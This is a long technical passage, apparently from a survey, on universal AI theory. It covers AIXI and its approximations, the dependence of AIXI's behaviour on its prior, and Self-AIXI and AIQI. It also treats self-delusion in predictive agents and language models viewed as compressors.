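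Filan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can compute either prior in polynomial time on all histories, even approximately. The proof again uses a sequence in which each symbol is the one to which the predictor assigns lower probability. If the predictor ran in polynomial time, so would the program that generates the sequence. The predictor should then learn the sequence with few mistakes, but it would be wrong at every step. More generally, a method that learns every sequence computable within some class of running times can't itself run within that class. In the extreme case, Solomonoff's predictor learns every computable sequence, so it can't itself be computable.

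### MC-AIXI-CTW

The remaining option is to restrict AIXI to a class of environments that a computer can handle efficiently. Veness, Ng, Hutter and colleagues did this in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009; journal version 2011), building what they describe as the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI. They called the agent MC-AIXI-CTW. "MC" stands for Monte Carlo, the use of random samples in planning, and "CTW" for context tree weighting, the prediction method.

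A context tree predicts the next bit from the last few bits. For example, it might use only the last bit if that bit was a 1, and the last two if it was a 0, so its contexts would be 1, 00 and 10. For each context, the tree counts how often a 0 and a 1 have followed. If a context has occurred nine times and a 1 followed eight times, the usual formula adds half an occurrence to each count, so the probability that the next bit is a 1 is 8.5/10, or 85%.

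Nobody knows in advance how far back to look, so the method averages over all trees up to a maximum depth, with simpler trees weighted more. With a maximum depth of 5, there are 458,330 trees, and each further level roughly squares the number. Context tree weighting, an algorithm from data compression, computes the exact average without examining the trees one by one. At each point where a tree could branch, it gives half the weight to stopping there and half to looking one bit further back. Many trees share the same branches, so the algorithm can store one combined result for each branch. When a new bit arrives, it updates only the branches that match the recent history, which means six updates for a depth of 5.

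Veness and colleagues adapted the method for an agent by encoding observations and rewards as bits and including the agent's actions in the contexts. The tree predicts what the environment will do after an action, but not the action itself. The average over trees replaces AIXI's average over programs. It covers a smaller class of models but still favors simpler ones.

Planning also has to be approximated. If an agent has 4 possible actions and the environment 16 possible responses, looking ahead ten steps means examining 64^10 futures, or about 10^18. MC-AIXI-CTW instead samples some of them with an adapted version of UCT, a search method that had already done well in problems with very many possible situations. The agent simulates one future at a time, drawing the environment's responses at random from the context trees' forecasts and recording the total reward at each point it passes through.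 In later simulations it favours actions with a high average reward so far, plus a bonus for those it has seldom tried. With enough simulations, the averages converge to the values a full search would give.

During each simulation, the agent updates its forecasts as if the simulated observations had really occurred. Without these updates, it would plan as though it could never learn anything. The updates let the search find actions worth taking for the information they provide. In the earlier example of two levers, a simulated pull of R that gives a reward of 1 makes later pulls of R look better within the same simulation, so the search can account for the benefit of trying R.

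Veness and colleagues prove that the agent's forecasts become accurate if its model class contains a good model of the environment. But the class excludes many simple regularities. No context tree of limited depth can represent the calculation of pi, so the agent would treat the digits as noise. It also can't connect an event with a cause further back than the maximum depth, unless the recent history contains a trace of that cause.

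The tests used small problems, including mazes, noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker, and a version of Pac-Man in which the agent saw only part of its surroundings. Without being told the rules, the agent learned the smaller games well and improved at Pac-Man without mastering it. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), a shorter account of the same work, concludes that a practical agent can largely preserve AIXI's generality. The results don't support so strong a claim, because although one program learned several different games, which was unusual at the time, all of them were simple enough that it could predict most of what mattered from short contexts.

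Neural networks have since replaced the context trees. DeepMind's MuZero (2020) learned Go, chess and Atari video games by combining tree search with a model learned by a neural network. David Silver worked on both MuZero and MC-AIXI-CTW, and both combine a learned model with a sampled search. But MuZero doesn't average over a defined class of environments, so it has no guarantee like the one Veness and colleagues proved.

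Work on AIXI has also moved away from long searches. Genewein and colleagues point to agents that rely mostly on the predictor, such as Self-AIXI, which predicts its own future behaviour as well as the environment's. It can then estimate how well an action would turn out if it carried on as usual afterwards, instead of searching for the best continuation at every step. Genewein and colleagues also suggest that a large network trained to predict varied data could approximate the universal predictor. But in 2026 they still say that practical, scalable algorithms are elusive, and they call versions of AIXI with a speed prior impractical.

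### Whether an incomputable ideal is useful

Veness and colleagues defend AIXI as a definition of optimal behaviour that can guide the design of practical algorithms. They compare it to minimax, the game theory rule of choosing the move with the best guaranteed outcome. No computer can apply minimax to the whole of chess, but chess programs became very strong by approximating it. Genewein and colleagues make a similar comparison with thermodynamics, which doesn't tell engineers how to build a modern combustion engine.

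AIXI is less useful as a benchmark than the comparison with thermodynamics suggests. An engineer can calculate a heat engine's maximum efficiency from two temperatures, measure a real engine and see how much room for improvement is left. Nobody can do this with AIXI, because its expected reward is incomputable. MC-AIXI-CTW's results in noughts and crosses can be compared with perfect play, but anyone can work out perfect play without AIXI.

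The main objection is that AIXI assumes away the hard part of intelligence. Schmidhuber distinguishes results that ignore practical feasibility from what he calls "true" time-optimality, which concerns how best to use limited computation on a given problem. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, the task is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. If the agent knows all the distances, it has nothing left to learn about the environment, and an ideal agent just compares every route. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10^16 routes, and with 60 there are more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The only difficulty is finding a good route without comparing them all, and AIXI's definition doesn't include a way to do that.

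Hutter accepts that assuming unlimited computation does not solve the travelling salesman problem. He replies that other problems, such as driving a car, would remain hard even with unlimited computation because nobody has specified them. He uses AIXI to separate the difficulty of specifying such a problem from that of computing the answer, and claims to have solved only the specification.

That is a fair defence of AIXI as a definition, but anyone who makes it concedes most of the objection about building intelligent systems. Genewein and colleagues, among them Hutter, write that adding computing power to a brute-force search fails in virtually every domain that isn't a toy, including chess. Progress has come from better prior assumptions, rules of thumb that narrow the search, and learned estimates of how good a position is. They add that the theory of universal AI has arguably not been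 the main driver of modern AI.

The proof about speed priors may explain why the theory has given so little practical guidance. Any agent with limited computation must fail to learn some environments that a slightly more powerful computer could generate, so its designer has to choose which ones it will fail to learn. AIXI's prior ranks environments by the length of their programs, but a short program can take too long for any computer to run. Veness and colleagues chose context trees because an efficient algorithm for averaging over them already existed. Neither that choice nor the later switch to neural networks follows from AIXI's equation.

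## How much AIXI's optimality depends on its prior

Even with unlimited computation, someone would have to choose AIXI's universal machine. This choice determines the length of every program, and therefore how much weight AIXI gives each environment before it has observed anything. Hutter nevertheless called the theory "parameter-free" in 2003. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), he listed the machine among AIXI's parameters and expected AIXI to be essentially independent of it, but noted that nobody had proved this. Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) then proved the opposite, showing that on some machines AIXI behaves very badly and never recovers.

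### Why a predictor recovers and an agent may not

For a predictor, the invariance theorem limits the damage from a bad choice of universal machine, because changing the machine adds at most a constant to the complexity of any source. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an extreme example. Let s be the string produced by a million coin tosses. An ordinary machine almost certainly has no short program for s, so it gives s a probability of about 2^−1,000,000. A second machine prints s if its program begins with a 0, and otherwise runs the remaining bits as the ordinary machine would. The second machine is also universal, but it gives s a probability of more than 1/2.

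A forecaster who used the second machine would start out expecting s. If the data differed from s at the hundredth bit, that bit would rule out the special program. All the remaining programs begin with a 1, so each has half the weight it would have on the ordinary machine. Halving every weight changes no forecast, so the two machines would give identical predictions from then on. The bad choice of machine would have added one bit of code length in total.

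A forecaster can correct its wrong expectations because the data arrive whatever it expects. An agent's expectations, however, affect its actions, which affect what it observes. If AIXI expects an action to be disastrous, it won't take that action, so it may never make the observation that would show the expectation to be false.

### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter turn this into a proof by building a prior that keeps AIXI to almost any policy they choose:

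1. Choose a computable policy, such as always pulling lever L, and a small number ε, such as 0.01.
2. Define a punishing world. While the agent follows the chosen policy, this world produces observations and rewards with exactly the probabilities that AIXI's ordinary mixture gives them. From the first departure on, every reward is 0, forever.
3. Give the punishing world a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, which is 0.005 here.

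The result, which they call the dogmatic prior, is a legitimate universal prior because every computable environment still has some weight.

The odds start at 100 to 1 in favour of the punishing world and stay there for as long as AIXI follows the policy, because both parts of the prior give the same probabilities to everything AIXI observes. AIXI decides whether to depart from the policy by comparing average rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. A departure earns nothing in the punishing world, so even if it earned the maximum reward under the ordinary mixture, its average would be only 1/101, or about 0.0099. AIXI therefore keeps to the policy as long as the ordinary mixture predicts an average reward above 0.01 for following it.

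Suppose L gives a reward of 0.5 and R would give 1. AIXI pulls L forever, because 0.5 is far more than 0.0099. A longer horizon made AIXI try R in the earlier lever example, but it doesn't help here because the expected punishment lasts as long as the horizon. Leike proves in his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), that such an agent's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value, but AIXI still learns nothing about R.

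The same construction can make AIXI worse than chance at prediction. If a task gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a policy that gets only every third bit right averages 1/3, so AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior never departs from it, although random guessing would average 1/2. The prior does not keep AIXI on this policy if AIXI counts only the next reward. Once AIXI has learned the sequence, it expects almost no reward for a wrong prediction, so it risks almost nothing by giving the right one.

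Leike and Hutter also describe an "indifference prior" for an agent that lives for a fixed m steps. If there are two possible actions, every program on the prior's reference machine starts with m bits, one per step, that determine whether the actions are swapped at that step. Each swap is as likely as not, so all policies have the same expected reward under this prior. This prior is easier to dismiss, because the machine has no program of m bits or fewer, and the result no longer holds if the agent lives longer than m steps.

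### What is left of the optimality results

Hutter's proof that AIXI is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere, is still correct. But Leike and Hutter prove that in the class of all computable environments every policy is Pareto-optimal, including one that always does nothing. If a rival does better than a given policy in some environment, the two must choose different actions after some shared history. Another computable environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the given policy's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. The rival does worse there, so the given policy is Pareto-optimal.

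The Legg–Hutter score depends just as heavily on the machine. Leike and Hutter use a version with discounted rewards, in which every score lies between 0 and 1. If AIXI uses a different machine from the test, and that machine gives it a dogmatic prior for a terrible policy, its score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. Changing the test has a similar effect. For example, the test could give a weight of 0.999 to a world where AIXI's usual first action leads to reward 0 forever and any other first action leads to reward 1 forever. AIXI would then score at most 0.001, while every policy that starts differently would score at least 0.999. On some machines, doing nothing scores almost as high as any policy can.

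AIXI is guaranteed the top score only when the agent and the test use the same machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI has no remaining optimality property that is both nontrivial and objective, and that it is a relative theory of intelligence. The scale that Genewein and colleagues describe, from human-level systems to AIXI, also depends on the machine. Changing the machine changes the agent at the scale's end point and can reorder the systems below it, even though they call the end point "theoretically well understood".

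Hutter's self-optimizing result for ergodic Markov decision processes still holds, because no mistake is permanent in these environments. A prior over them therefore cannot include a world with endless punishment.

Nobody is likely to choose a dogmatic machine by accident, because in an ordinary programming language, endless punishment for a departure presumably takes about as many bits to describe as endless reward for it. But milder effects can occur without anyone designing the machine to cause them. In the lever example, eight extra bits in one program were enough to stop AIXI from exploring unless its horizon was very long.

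### Exploring by Thompson sampling

Since AIXI fails by exploring too little, one remedy is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) studied Thompson sampling, a method that dates from 1933. The agent draws one environment at random, according to its current probabilities, and follows the best policy for that environment. It keeps to that policy long enough to cover nearly all the future reward it counts, then draws again.

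Under the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01, about one draw in a hundred comes from the ordinary mixture. Eventually the agent draws a world where R is better, pulls R and receives a reward, which reduces the probability of the punishing world to zero.

Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap between the agent's performance and the best possible shrinks to zero in every environment in the class. This holds for any prior that gives every environment in the class some weight, so it doesn't depend on the machine. But the proof gives no rate, and a bad prior can delay the improvement enormously. The agent may also keep making mistakes forever, as long as they become less likely. In one example, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, and a detour gives none unless a better path has opened at some unknown time. The agent can never rule out that the path will open later, so it has to keep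 checking, and it loses some reward each time it checks and the path is still closed.

Traps are a more serious problem. Once an agent is stuck where every reward is 0, all its actions are equally good, so it counts as optimal. Leike and colleagues point out that an agent with this guarantee has to explore every trap, in case one contains a large reward. They prove that the average reward lost per step shrinks to zero only if the environment lets the agent recover from its mistakes and the agent's horizon grows more slowly than its age.

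Exploration can also lose far more reward than it gains. Suppose one lever always gives 0.999 points, one of 1,000 others always gives 1, and the rest give nothing. Over 1,000 steps, the Bayes-optimal agent keeps pulling the first lever and loses about 1 point compared with an agent that knows the best lever. Thompson sampling tries about 500 of the others before it finds the best one, and loses about 500 points.

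Another method, Lattimore's BayesExp, adds phases in which the agent acts to gain information, much as Schmidhuber's curious agents do. It has a comparable guarantee, but Leike and Hutter note that it must take actions it expects to be extremely dangerous or to lose a great deal of reward. AIXI explores only when it expects the information to be worth the lost reward, an attractive property that both methods give up.

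### The search for a natural machine

If the problem comes from bad universal machines, defining a good one would solve it. Hutter called finding natural universal machines the most important open problem in universal induction, and probably the hardest. One test is whether a candidate and an agreed reference machine can each simulate the other with a short interpreter. For a long-lived agent, this test would exclude the machine behind the indifference prior, because running an ordinary program on it takes m extra bits.

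The dogmatic prior can pass the test. With ε = 0.01, Leike and Hutter's figures imply that 7 extra bits are enough to run the ordinary machine's programs on the dogmatic one. To run the dogmatic machine's programs on the ordinary one, the interpreter has to describe the ordinary machine, the policy and ε, which needn't take many bits if all three are simple. A 7-bit difference adds only about 2.4 to the bound on a predictor's total squared error, but it can determine everything an agent does. Leike and Hutter add that the test merely shifts the arbitrary choice to the reference machine.

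Müller tried to measure how natural a machine is without choosing a reference machine. In his example, the bad machine can imitate the ordinary one after reading one extra bit, but the ordinary machine needs the million bits of s to imitate the bad one. He proposed that unnatural machines are generally hard to imitate. A universal machine fed random bits will behave like one machine after another. If this random walk settled into spending a fixed share of its time at each machine, those shares would measure how natural the machines are.

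However, the walk doesn't settle. Müller constructs an endless series of universal machines in which machine i leads to the next with probability 1 − 2^−i. The chance of following the series forever is at least 1/2 · 3/4 · 7/8 · …, or about 29%, so the walk may never return to where it began. Some restricted sets of machines have stable shares, but Müller proves that no such set is the only candidate. Relabelling the outputs of all the machines in one of these sets produces a set whose shares are just as stable, and for many relabellings this set is different from the original.

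Müller argues that every other attempt to eliminate the dependence must fail too, because there is always more than one way to encode the same objects as strings. His theorems cover only his own method, and he argues for the wider claim informally. People could still agree on an encoding and exclude machines with obvious threats built in. But that would require judging which environments are plausible, and Hutter wanted an agent that needs no such judgement.

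### Letting data supply the prior

Rathmanner and Hutter suggest giving a predictor all existing scientific knowledge before the sequence it has to predict, and *Universal Learning Theory* (2011) does too. The predictor then has a lot of earlier data even when the sequence is short, so the choice of machine has little effect on the forecast. *Extending Universal Intelligence Models with Formal Notion of Representation* (2013) treats the choice of machine as a useful way to supply prior knowledge, but warns that it can take an extremely large amount of data to outweigh that choice.

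In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) spreads the initial weight over all universal machines and updates it on a dataset. Machines gain weight relative to those that gave the data a lower probability. Young shows that this is equivalent to a Solomonoff predictor changing its machine to fit the data. If the source of the data starts with a weight of 2^−1000, the method needs at most 1,000 more bits to encode the dataset than a predictor that uses the source itself, however large the dataset is. For a million documents, that is an average of at most 0.001 bits per document. But someone still has to choose the initial weights, and Young's results cover only prediction.

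An agent with a dogmatic prior could read every physics textbook and still never depart from its policy. While the agent follows the policy, the punishing world and the ordinary mixture assign the same probability to everything it observes, including reports of other agents pulling R unharmed, so the odds stay at 100 to 1. The agent can rule out the punishing world only by departing from the policy itself, as it would if its trainers chose its first million actions at random. Even then, a different prior could favor a world that punishes only departures after step one million, since specifying that step takes few bits.

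### Schmidhuber's dependence on the observer

Schmidhuber's theory of curiosity defines beauty and interest relative to a particular observer, so it doesn't need a universal measure of simplicity. Hutter can't accept dependence on the observer as easily, because he wants to identify the most intelligent agent.

Schmidhuber's theory doesn't rank agents or guarantee that a learner will overcome a bad start. Curiosity wouldn't necessarily make a dogmatic agent explore, either. In Leike and Hutter's punishing world, every observation is the same after the agent departs from its prescribed policy, so it soon has nothing left to learn. A controller that expected this would expect little intrinsic reward from departing.

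## Whether a good predictor is already a good agent

Even with a well-chosen prior, AIXI can't choose its actions from forecasts alone, because its planner still has to search for the best ones. Suppose the predictor is perfect and the world contains no randomness. With 10 possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10^20 sequences to compare, and a computer that forecast the outcomes of a billion per second would need more than 3,000 years. The travelling salesman problem is hard for the same reason, even when the agent knows all the distances.

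AIXI also repeats its search after every observation. Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2023) call this wasteful in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, because the agent throws away the computation from the previous step. MuZero keeps some of that computation by training its network to predict the moves its search has found, so the next search starts from better guesses. Catt and colleagues designed an ideal agent that replaces the search with predictions of its own behaviour.

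### Self-AIXI

Self-AIXI has AIXI's mixture of environments and also a mixture of policies, which predicts the agent's next action from its history. For each available action, it calculates the expected reward of taking that action once and then behaving as the policy mixture predicts. It takes the action with the highest value:

action = argmax(a) Σ(ν) Σ(π) w(ν) · ω(π) · Q(ν, π, a)

Here w(ν) and ω(π) are the current probabilities of environment ν and policy π. Q(ν, π, a) is the expected discounted reward in ν from taking action a now and following π afterwards.

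In the playground example, resting earns 1 per step, climbing earns 0 and sliding down earns 16. Suppose the policy mixture gives the agent a 50% chance of sliding down once it has climbed. Climbing is then worth 8 on average and resting for two steps is worth 2, so the agent climbs. At the top, sliding has the highest value, so the agent slides. The mixture updates on this choice and gives sliding a higher probability next time, which raises the value of climbing.

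With 10 possible actions at each of 20 steps, Self-AIXI has to evaluate only 200 actions. Each action's value is still an average over many possible futures, but an average is usually easier to estimate than the value of the best possible continuation.

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected reward converges to AIXI's over the histories that Self-AIXI produces. The proof uses the standard result that if changing a single action wouldn't improve a policy after any history, changing several wouldn't either. As Self-AIXI's predictions of its own actions become accurate, the gain from changing one action shrinks to zero. In small experiments with context trees, an approximation of Self-AIXI beat an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

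The theorem assumes that the policy mixture includes Self-AIXI's own policy. A mixture of computable policies can't include it, because Self-AIXI is incomputable. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) develops the usual solution, a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle. The oracle answers whether a program's output probability is above a given threshold, even if the program can itself consult the oracle. If the probability exactly equals the threshold, the oracle may answer at random, which prevents contradictions. With such an oracle, a class of policies can contain the best response to a mixture of the whole class.

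Catt and colleagues also need a condition they call "sensible off-policy". On average, the agent's shortfall from the best possible value must be only slightly larger after the worst action it could take next than after the action it does take. With a discount factor of 0.95, the difference must stay below about 5%. They conjecture that the condition holds in all but exotic cases.

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, replies that this "essentially assumes the conclusion". In his example, an agent on an island wants to reach another island. It swims well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Say staying put is worth 0.5, arriving is worth 1 and drowning is worth 0. If the policy mixture gives only a 40% chance that the agent will swim after jumping in, jumping is worth 0.4, so the agent stays. Once in the water it would swim, because swimming is worth more than sinking,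 but it never jumps and so never corrects the forecast. AIXI would plan both steps together and jump.

Wyeth tried to prove that a similar agent would be nearly optimal if it were nearly certain of its own future choices, but he has since marked the proof as broken. He also sees a reason not to plan both steps together, since an agent that assumes it will follow its plan can't allow for damage that might change its later actions.

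*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) notes that Self-AIXI must still explore enough to learn how the world works. *A Model-Free Universal AI* proposes making it act at random on a small fraction of steps. The agent on the island then eventually jumps and gets data about what it does in the water. With this change, the agent's value eventually comes within a chosen margin ε of the best possible without the off-policy condition, though the policy class must still contain the agent.

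### AIQI

Self-AIXI still needs a model of its environment. The main proposal in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, an agent called AIQI, has none. It predicts a single number, the return, which is the discounted total reward over the next H steps. Its estimate of an action's value is

Q̂(h, a) = Σ(z) z · ψ(z | h, a),

where h is the history, z ranges over the possible returns rounded to one of M levels, and ψ is a Bayesian mixture of return predictors. AIQI takes the action with the highest estimate, except that with a small probability τ it picks one at random.

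The agent can't compute an action's return until H steps have passed, so the most recent returns are always missing. AIQI therefore uses N separate predictors, where N is at least H, and each one records a return only every N steps. With H = 3 and N = 4, for example, one predictor covers steps 1, 5, 9 and so on. By step 9, the return for step 5 is available, because it depends on the rewards at steps 5, 6 and 7.

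The main theorem states that, with probability 1, AIQI's value eventually stays within ε of the best possible in every environment in its class. For a discount factor of 0.95 and ε = 0.1, the sufficient conditions in the theorem are:

- random actions on at most one step in 2,000
- returns over the next 149 steps, rounded to at least 2,000 levels
- at least 226 separate predictors.

In some respects this is a stronger guarantee than AIXI's. Tor Lattimore and Hutter had shown that no deterministic agent, including AIXI, can achieve it in general for ε below 1/4. But like the result for Thompson sampling, the theorem gives no rate of convergence, and an agent stuck in a trap still counts as optimal under it. AIQI must also satisfy a condition similar to Self-AIXI's, that its mixture includes the true return predictor, which depends on AIQI's own behaviour. A reflective oracle can again satisfy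 this condition.

AIQI doesn't simulate anything, so it may have to search by acting in the world, whereas AIXI can search in its model. If AIQI has 10 possible actions and takes a random one every 2,000 steps on average, exploration picks any particular action about once in 20,000 steps, and any particular pair of actions in a row about once in 400 million. Often one random action is enough, as with the swimmer. But if only one exact sequence of 20 actions earns a reward and nothing hints at which one, AIQI would take astronomically long to find it.

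AIQI also depends on learning from its own behaviour. *A Model-Free Universal AI* proves that AIQI can fail if another policy produced its history, even where AIXI would succeed. AIQI then learns which actions had high returns for that policy. After watching people jump into water and sink, it would predict a low return for jumping in, even if it could swim.

### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

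A simpler way to turn a predictor into an agent is to train it on a record of an expert's actions and their results, and then have it do whatever it predicts the expert would do next. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), whose co-authors include Hutter and Legg, shows that this can fail even if the predictions are perfect.

Their example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The record shows which box she opened and what she found, but not what she knew. A predictor trained on this record gives each box a probability of 1/2. After she opens box 1, it correctly predicts a prize with certainty.

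Now the predictor has to choose. It picks box 1 at random, adds this choice to the history and again predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is 1/2. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the prize is in box 1, given that the expert opened box 1, is

(1 · ½) / (1 · ½ + 0 · ½) = 1.

The 1 and the 0 in this formula are the probabilities that the expert would open box 1 if the prize were in box 1 or box 2, respectively. They don't apply to a choice made without knowing where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues call the error of applying them to such a choice a self-delusion.

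The error can survive contrary evidence. In another of their examples, one of five levers pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best lever with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose a predictor that imitates her pulls lever 3 first and gets nothing. If it treats the pull as the expert's, the pull raises the probability that lever 3 is best from 20% to 60%, and the missing reward lowers it only to 33%. Updating on the missing reward alone would give the correct figure, about 8%. The unrewarded pull therefore makes the predictor more likely to pull lever 3 again. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for such a predictor, and in two of them it settled mostly on a wrong lever.

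Their remedy is to treat the agent's own actions as interventions. In the theory of causation, an intervention sets a variable from outside, which breaks the link between the variable and its usual causes. The agent therefore leaves out the probability that the expert would have chosen the action, and updates only on what happens afterwards. Its estimate of the chance of a prize then stays at 1/2 until the box is open. In the lever example, this method amounts to Thompson sampling, and in all three printed runs the agent was mostly pulling the best lever by the end.

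The remedy requires knowledge that the record may not contain. If every box the expert opens contains a prize, she might have inside information, or all the boxes might contain prizes. Both explanations fit the record equally well, and more data of the same kind can't settle which is right, but they imply different chances of finding a prize for someone who picks at random. Ortega and colleagues suggest having the expert say what she would do in each situation the learner reaches, but this works only while an expert is available. The problem doesn't arise if the record includes everything that influenced her choices, and it is small if the observations soon reveal what she knew.

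AIXI avoids self-delusion because its programs take actions as inputs and don't predict them, so an action can't by itself change the weight of any program. Self-AIXI does predict its actions, but it updates its beliefs about policies separately from those about the environment. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study a variant that predicts actions and observations together as a single sequence. They find that its forecasts can fail to converge after sufficiently unfortunate actions, though Wyeth says nobody knows whether the agent would take them.

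However, an agent should sometimes treat its own actions as evidence. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that if two copies of a program face the same decision, each copy's choice is good evidence of what the other will do.

### Retraining on one's own actions

Another error doesn't depend on hidden information. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. If the players in the training data choose at random, a quarter of those who start with a diamond win and half of those who start with a heart win, so only a third of the winners started with a diamond.

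A model that has learned this perfectly and is set to play as a winner would starts with a diamond only a third of the time. When it does, it always picks two more diamonds and wins. Its first choice reflects how the players in the data would have continued, much as Wyeth's swimmer stays ashore because it predicts its own behaviour poorly.

Douglas and colleagues retrain the model on the games it has won. It starts with a diamond half the time after one round, two thirds after two and four fifths after three, with the odds doubling each round. They prove that retraining converges to an optimal policy in games of limited length with a single win-or-lose reward, provided the initial policy gives every action some probability. In an experiment with noughts and crosses, where a win scored 1 and a draw 0.5, two rounds raised the model's average score against a random opponent from 0.71 to 0.83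 when it moved first.

They also tested self-delusion with a padlock of 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the other five varied. The experts in the training data always knew the full code, so the model learned to predict success even after its own guesses. Training it on its own games, with failures labelled, cut their measure of this error from 1.39 to 0.18, but its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. A model trained only on random play had a success rate of 0.05%. The demonstrations provided nearly all of the skill, and practice mainly corrected the model's forecasts of its own success.

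### Goals, search and exploration

Self-AIXI shows that an ideal agent doesn't need a separate planner that searches whole sequences of actions. It doesn't show that planning is unnecessary, because a universal predictor includes programs that plan. To predict a strong chess player's next move, a program has to find a strong move, whether by search or by a shortcut learned earlier. Catt and colleagues note that a mixture of all computable policies can represent policy evaluation and improvement within itself. On a real computer, self-prediction can move much of the computation from decision time to training, as in MuZero. But it won't find the traveling salesman's shortest route any faster unless the predictor learns a better method than comparing routes.

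The goal is also separate from the forecasts. If AIXI's designer reversed the sign of every reward in the planner and left the predictor alone, the agent would forecast just as well but choose the actions it had ranked last. In AIQI the goal and the forecasts are harder to separate, but only because its designers designed it to predict reward.

Forecasts don't determine how the agent explores, either. Hutter leaves exploration to AIXI's planner and Schmidhuber leaves it to his controller, so neither builds an agent from a predictor alone. AIQI and the repaired Self-AIXI rely on random choices to explore.

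## Whether better compression means more intelligence

Hutter and Schmidhuber developed their theories before any system could both compress data and answer exam questions. Large language models can do both, so researchers can now check whether the systems that compress best are also the most capable.

### Language models as compressors

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text from the tokens before it. The training algorithm minimizes the average of −log2 p, where p is the probability the model gives to each token that occurs. This average is the text's code length per token, so pretraining searches for the model that compresses the text best.

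Arithmetic coding uses such forecasts to encode text as a file. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first symbols in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part belonging to the symbol that occurred, divides that part among the possible second symbols, and so on. After a symbol with probability 0.45 and another with probability 0.6, the interval is 0.27 wide. At the end the encoder writes a number inside the last interval, which takes more digits when the interval is narrower. A decoder with the same model repeats the divisions to recover the text.

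In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, including Hutter and Veness, tried this with existing language models. One was DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They tested the models on a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech. The models could take in only a short stretch of data at a time, so they compressed it in separate pieces of 2,048 bytes. The table gives compressed size as a percentage of the original. The first four programs in it worked on whole files.

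| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general) | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| LZMA2 (general) | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 |
| PNG (images) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC (audio) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Chinchilla, parameters not counted | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| Chinchilla, parameters counted | 14,008 | 14,048 | 14,021 |
| Transformer with 3.2 million parameters, counted | 17.7 | 216.5 | 228.9 |

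(The paper's abstract gives better figures for Chinchilla on images and speech, 43.4% and 16.4%, which don't match its own table of results.)

The Wikipedia result is the least surprising, since Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia. But Chinchilla also compressed images and speech better than the specialized programs, even though it had trained almost entirely on text. Its parameters stayed fixed during the test, so it must have picked up the regularities in each piece from that piece's earlier bytes.

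In *Compression and Intelligence*, Greene (2026) reduced the role of memorization by testing the Qwen3 models on news articles published about a year after the models' release. The smallest model, with 600 million parameters, needed 0.80 bits per byte to encode the articles, compared with 0.60 for the 14-billion-parameter model and 2.47 for the standard compression program zstd. All the models did much worse on James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*, where even the largest needed 1.87 bits per byte.

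These comparisons leave out the size of the model, which the receiver also needs to decompress the data. Chinchilla's parameters take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, so one gigabyte of data compressed with it, plus the model, would take up about 140 times as much space as the original. The size of the parameters is fixed, however, so it matters less as the data grow. Greene estimates that the smallest Qwen3 model, with its parameters included, would compress better than zstd after about 2.9 gigabytes of similar news.

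For a single gigabyte of data, a much smaller network is the better choice. *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (2024) found that small pretrained networks beat the standard compression programs even when the networks' parameters were counted in the compressed size. But Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, point out that these networks, with up to 20 million parameters, did well only on the kinds of data they had trained on. Chinchilla's smallest version, with about a billion parameters, could compress speech without having trained on it. It is not known where between those sizes this more general ability appears, and the variety of the training data may matter as much as the size.

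### Training a network on random programs

A network can learn to do Bayesian prediction without anyone programming it to. Suppose it trains on many short sequences of coin tosses, half from coins that land heads 90% of the time and half from coins that land heads 10% of the time, with no labels showing which kind of coin produced each sequence. After one head, the coin is of the first kind with probability 0.9, so the chance of another head is 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82. This forecast has the lowest average loss, so a network that minimizes the loss must output 0.82 here. It must also match Bayesian updating after every other sequence of tosses, even though its parameters no longer change after training.

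Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, replaced the coins with random programs. The outputs of a universal machine fed random bits follow the Solomonoff prior by definition, so a network that predicted them as well as possible would be doing Solomonoff induction. Nobody can compute the prior, but sampling from it only requires running programs. A real computer has to limit the programs' length and running time, but Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that the resulting distribution converges to the Solomonoff prior as those limits rise.

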